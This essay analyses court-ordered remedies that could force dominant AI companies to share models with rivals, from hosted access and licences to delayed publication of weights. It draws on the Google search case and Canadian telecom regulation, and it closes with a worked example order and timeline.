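The uncertainty affects both the companies that provide hosted access and those that rely on it. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that American developers' main products "can be suspended with little warning". Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave investors a similar warning as it prepared to sell shares, saying that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business. A rival that depends on Anthropic or a similar company for access faces this risk as well as the risk that the company itself will cut it off.

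Toh and Jain would have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, decide which kinds of user may have which models. That could separate decisions about danger from the company's commercial interests and the government's disputes. A court would still need to review the body's decisions, because a safety institute has no particular skill in judging whether a restriction harms competition.

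The court should decide whether to end access permanently. At that stage, both sides have time to produce evidence and question each other's experts, and the judge can ask whether a smaller change, such as a new safeguard or the removal of one customer, would be enough. A company should have to meet the ordinary test for changing an order if it wants to end the whole duty, or prove a serious breach by a rival if it wants to expel only that rival.

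A reversal on appeal removes the legal basis for the order, so nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. The judge can end the service or the licence, then decide what happens to anything the rivals still hold. If the original terms covered distilled models, the judge can make the rivals delete them or pay for them. Hosted access makes underpayment easier to correct, because the provider has records of how much each rival used and paid. A court that finds the price was too low can calculate the difference and order the rival to pay it.

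## Phased obligations and the order of steps

A court can order several kinds of access in sequence, so that rivals get some access soon and the irreversible release of the weights comes last. Each step needs a trigger and somebody to decide whether it has occurred. The court also has to specify what happens if nobody decides, because that rule determines which side gains from delay.

### Access that widens after tests

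A widening order starts with a limited service and adds to it as the model or its recipients pass tests. A rival might begin with ordinary hosted access, get permission to fine-tune the model after passing a security audit, and receive the weights under licence once testers have checked the model for dangerous abilities.

Under the EU's order on Google's search data, search engines that license the data from January 2027 must first pass external audits (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). DuckDuckGo objects that no outsider will check the figures Google reports about its own costs and about the filter it applies to the data. The costs affect what rivals pay, because the price of their five years of access is cost-based, and the filter affects how much data they receive. Google tried and failed to have more than 90% of unique queries removed (Rijo,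 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Under that filter, a rival could have passed every audit and still received very little data.

An independent tester should decide when access widens, because a company under an antitrust order has a reason to want its model to fail safety tests. Developers normally want their models to pass. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models to run more safety tests, but it wanted to publish them and did so less than four weeks later. A company that does not want to share its model gains another month of exclusive use each time the model fails, so it could leave a safeguard weak or give the tester an unfinished version.

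Swapping versions has a precedent. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a popular public ranking of chatbots, where it came second. The version that people could download later placed about thirtieth. Meta was trying to make its model look better, but a company could use the same trick to make its model look worse. The tester should therefore examine the version that customers use, and a failed test should carry a penalty, such as having to cut the price of hosted access until the company fixes the fault.

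If the tester never reports, access normally stays at its current level, which suits the company. Under automatic progression, the next step instead begins on a set date unless somebody shows a specific danger. This is a good rule for steps a court can reverse, such as admitting more rivals to a hosted service. It would be reckless for publication, because a missed deadline could put the weights on the internet.

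Weights can also be published in stages. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the largest in November, when the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could learn from each release before deciding on the next. In August, however, two computer science graduates published their own model of about the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. After that, withholding the largest version until November achieved little, but only OpenAI could decide to release it sooner.

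### Access that shrinks so that rivals build their own

The Google search judgment uses the opposite design for rivals' access to live search results, which Judge Mehta intended as a temporary "bridge". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia lets a rival get Google's results for at most 40% of its annual US queries in the first year of its five-year licence. The cap then declines, at a pace the court will set after consulting the plaintiffs and the Technical Committee.

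The rival chooses which queries to send, so it can answer common searches itself and use Google for rare ones, where a small search engine is weakest. The rival must submit audits of its use to the committee. Google is not allowed to let a rival exceed the cap, even if both want to, presumably because a rival that stays dependent on Google is not much of a threat.

The judgment does not say how fast the cap will fall. Suppose it drops by eight percentage points a year, and a successful rival starts with 100 million searches and doubles every year:

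| Year | Cap | Rival's searches (millions) | Google may answer (millions) | Rival must answer itself (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 32% | 200 | 64 | 136 |
| 3 | 24% | 400 | 96 | 304 |
| 4 | 16% | 800 | 128 | 672 |
| 5 | 8% | 1,600 | 128 | 1,472 |

Because the cap is a share of the rival's searches, this rival gets more help from Google in the fifth year than in the first. But its own system has to handle almost 25 times as many searches, while a rival that did not grow would only have to increase from 60 million to 92 million. The most successful companies therefore have to expand their own systems the most, which may be fair, since they also have the most revenue.

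A phased obligation fails if nobody can build a replacement in time. The judge based the five-year period on testimony from likely recipients, and noted that Brave, a small search company, had stopped relying on outside results within about two years. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, was less definite. PPC Land's *Google emphasizes AI competition after court rejects Chrome breakup demands* quotes him as saying that failing to build an independent index within five years would be a reason to "re-evaluate" the company's strategy.

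The default is also weak because the clause gives a number only for the first year. If the court never sets the pace, the parties will have to argue about what "decline" requires in the second year. A court could avoid this by writing a full schedule into the order and letting either side ask to change it.

A shrinking cap could also work for a hosted AI model. A rival would send its hardest requests to the dominant company's model and answer the rest with its own. The court would have to decide what counts toward the cap, because an AI agent may make hundreds of requests to finish one job. A shrinking cap would also give the rival a strong reason to distil the model early, so the order would need its limits on training from the first day.

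### Whether anyone believes a deadline

Rivals have less reason to build their own systems if they expect the court to extend their access. Canada's experience with local telephone service suggests they may be right.

In May 1997 Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, made the established telephone companies lease parts of their networks to newcomers. For parts that the newcomers might eventually build or buy elsewhere, such as lines to homes in areas that were cheap to serve, the duty was to end after five years. In July 2000 the regulator announced a preliminary view that five years was too short. In March 2001, fourteen months before the deadline, it extended the duty without setting a new end date (CRTC 2001).

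Nearly all the newcomers had asked for more time, typically another three to five years followed by a review. One newcomer, Futureway, instead sided with the established companies, which argued that longer access would remove the incentive to build. Two of the established companies, Bell Canada and TELUS, would accept some extension. TELUS suggested 18 months, but both insisted that the new date be "firm and final".

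Many of the newcomers' reasons for these requests were outside their control, so the requests do not prove that they had counted on an extension from the start. The five years began before the regulator had settled the prices or the arrangements for customers to keep their numbers, so part of that time passed before anyone could compete properly. Newcomers also had trouble getting into buildings and laying cables under streets. AT&T Canada calculated that it would need more than 200 sets of connections to link directly with seven other carriers, instead of the 18 it used to reach them through the established companies.

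The regulator found that the established companies were still the only source of these facilities in virtually all cases. It refused to set another end date for the duty because nobody could forecast how competition would develop. Too early a date would hamper the newcomers, and too late a date would be unfair to the companies that had to serve them. The duty would instead last until an established company proved that a particular area had enough competition.

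The regulator also declined to say how much competition was enough. Consumer and anti-poverty groups had proposed that the established company should have less than 60% of the lines and that at least two competitors should each serve 10%, but the regulator thought it premature to adopt a test. The established companies therefore bore a burden of proof without a defined standard to meet. CRTC (2008) later reconsidered the whole framework, including when to review it next.

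A regulator that set a deadline to create competition will be reluctant to enforce it if doing so would destroy existing competition, and rivals can anticipate this. The regulator denied that an open-ended duty would much reduce investment, because it expected most newcomers to combine leased lines with their own. That is plausible for a telephone company that can build one street at a time, but less so for an AI company, which may have to pay for a complete training run before it has a model to sell.

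A court can make its deadline more believable by deciding early which reasons will justify an extension. Delay by the dominant company should extend access by the same number of days, but a rival's failure to invest should not. The access period should also start when access begins. Google's licences already meet that condition, since their five years run from signature.

### Publication after a delay

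A court could let the company keep a model private for a year or two and then require it to publish the weights. The requirement could take effect on a set date or when a newer model arrives. The company would earn money from the model while it was new, and rivals would eventually get a copy they could keep.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done something like this voluntarily. It published the weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, about four months after launch. In February 2025, when the company launched Grok 3, Musk said it would release Grok 2 once the new model was mature and stable, probably within a few months. The weights came out in August, roughly six months later and a year after Grok 2 had first appeared. Musk then said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. That would have been February 2026, and xAI does not appear to have met the date.

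xAI kept its promise about Grok 2, but the timetable was vague because the company itself decided when the newer model was mature. Under an order with the same trigger, the dominant company would have a reason to call its new product a "preview" for as long as possible, so a fixed date is harder to evade.

Some software licences go further and require no later decision to open the code. Under the Business Source License, created by the database company MariaDB, a company publishes its source code but restricts some commercial uses. Each version becomes open source on a stated date, no more than four years after its release. Cockroach Labs, another database company, adopted the licence in 2019 with a three-year delay. In 2024 it announced that new versions would use a different licence, but it could not withdraw its promise to make the versions already released open source.

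This works because users already have the code when the date arrives, and only their permission changes. Doing the same with weights would mean handing over the files on the first day and relying on a licence to control them, which is effectively publication. A closer equivalent would be escrow, in which a neutral custodian holds the files and releases them on a stated condition. Business customers have long used escrow to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. If the court orders publication on a set date unless it objects, the custodian can act without the company's help. But that default is dangerous for a model whose risks nobody has examined, and escrow creates an extra copy that somebody could steal.

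Old weights may also be of little use to rivals. By the time xAI published Grok 2, developers could already download newer models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Grok 2's files took up about 500 gigabytes, and xAI recommended running the model on eight large AI chips. xAI's licence also barred people from using Grok 2 to train other general-purpose models, one of the uses a rival might value most.

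Ideally, a court would order a model's weights published after open models had matched its dangerous abilities but while it was still better than them at ordinary work. Currently, however, open models take longer to catch up in cybersecurity than in general ability, so by the time publication added little danger, it would often do little for competition. There will be exceptions, such as a model that is unusually good at reading medical records but no better than others at breaking into computers.

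### One order from start to finish

Suppose a court finds that an AI company used exclusive contracts to shut out its rivals, and the company appeals. The order bans the contracts immediately. It also requires the company to offer hosted access within two months, under a temporary contract attached to the judgment, at a price no higher than any other customer pays. The company must keep a copy of each model the order covers, but it does not have to give the weights to anyone.

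If the company wins its appeal, the rivals get a six-month wind-down. They may continue serving existing customers, at the company's normal price, but may not sign new ones. This burdens a company that has just won, but a short wind-down is justifiable because a hospital or a bank that bought a rival's product had no part in the dispute and needs time to switch. The access contract should include the right to a wind-down, so that the right does not depend entirely on an order that no longer exists.

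If the order survives, a few rivals can apply for revocable licences to hold the weights. An auditor checks each rival's security, and a separate tester examines the model. Once both approve, the licence begins automatically unless the court finds a specific danger within 30 days. Until both have reported, the rival stays on hosted access, and the court sets a deadline for any late report.

The court reviews the whole arrangement one year after the first licence begins, or on a fixed backup date if no rival has obtained a licence. It can then end access, continue it, limit it with a cap that falls over time, or consider publishing the weights. Ending access requires 12 months' notice, except in an emergency. If the court does not rule, existing access continues and the weights stay private.

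The judge may order publication only after making four written findings, each of which the party asking for publication must prove. The first is that rivals are still shut out and that their lack of weights is a main reason. The second is that hosted access and licences have been fairly tried and cannot solve the problem. The third is that independent tests, including tests of copies deliberately altered to be dangerous, show that publication would add little to the risk that open models already create. The fourth is that the model is still good enough to help rivals.

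The company can appeal against these findings, and the weights stay private until that appeal ends. Security teams then get access 60 days before the public does, so that they can fix what the model finds. The following dates assume that the first appeal takes 18 months and the second takes a year:

| Step | Earliest start | If nobody decides | What a court can still take back |
|---|---|---|---|
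| Hosted access | Month 2 | It continues | The service, but not everything rivals learned or saved |
| Revocable licences | Month 21 | The rival stays on hosted access | The licensed copies, unless one has leaked |
| Review | Month 33 | Existing access continues and the weights stay private | The same as before the review |
| Publication | About month 50 | It does not happen | **Nothing that others have downloaded** |

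The release becomes irreversible at the first public download. Until then, the judge can stop it, even on the last day of the notice period. The risk of permanent loss begins earlier, with the first licence, because a single leak would have the same result. The order therefore requires an audit at the licensing step and does not let that step begin merely because a date has passed.

Courts might hesitate to write the last step into an order. Judges Mehta and Brinkema both declined to order conditional sales of parts of Google. The model order is more modest because it provides for a review and leaves the result open, as the 1953 shoe machinery decree did. But a company would still call it a threat to take its main asset based on facts not yet proved.

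### What going slowly costs

The Google case shows how much time the first step alone can take. According to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the court appointed the first three members of the Technical Committee in January, but they could not start properly until March 30 because the parties were negotiating the members' service, confidentiality and indemnity agreements. The licence templates were originally due 60 days after the judgment took effect, but the court moved the deadline to 60 days after the appointment of the last two members. In May, the plaintiffs expected rivals to get access no earlier than late fall 2026 or early winter 2027.

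Google did not cause all of this delay. Judge Mehta had expected set-up to take a year and allowed for it in the six-year term. The plaintiffs complained that Google had gone more than a month without naming a security expert whom the committee wanted to interview, but they also reported that it produced licensing documents within four days of another request. The contract bans, which needed no committee, took effect in February. Rijo reports that the judge in the advertising case expects the remedies to take up to 15 months to put in place, and Google's draft could leave websites outside the United States waiting 24 months.

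Delay benefits the dominant company even when the company didn't cause it. A court can reduce this advantage by attaching a usable contract to the judgment, as in the model order, instead of asking a new committee to write one. Hosted access to AI is easier to start quickly than data sharing because the company already sells it and has the contracts, prices and software in place. The company could still dispute who qualifies, so the court could admit any established business that passes a basic identity check and apply stricter tests before allowing fine-tuning or granting licences.

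More steps also mean more disputes. In his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Mehta was wary of becoming "a referee to the minutiae". The model order adds a tester, an auditor, a review and possibly a second appeal. Automatic progression helps because a company that objects has to persuade the judge before the next step's date, and can't delay the step just by prolonging the dispute.

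Phasing the obligations does not shorten the wait for publication, which could take more than four years. The order should therefore cover the model the company is selling when the judge makes the findings, not the one it sold at trial. Even that model would be about a year old after the second appeal, and possibly no better than free alternatives. The judge would have to check the fourth finding again just before release, and in many cases would find that publication no longer served a purpose.

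The possibility of publication could be useful even if the weights are never published. Before ordering publication, the court must find, among other things, that hosted access and licences have failed, so a company that wants to keep its weights private has a reason to serve its rivals well. This incentive depends on the company believing that the judge would order publication, and a judge who has already extended two deadlines and accepted poor service will have trouble convincing it.
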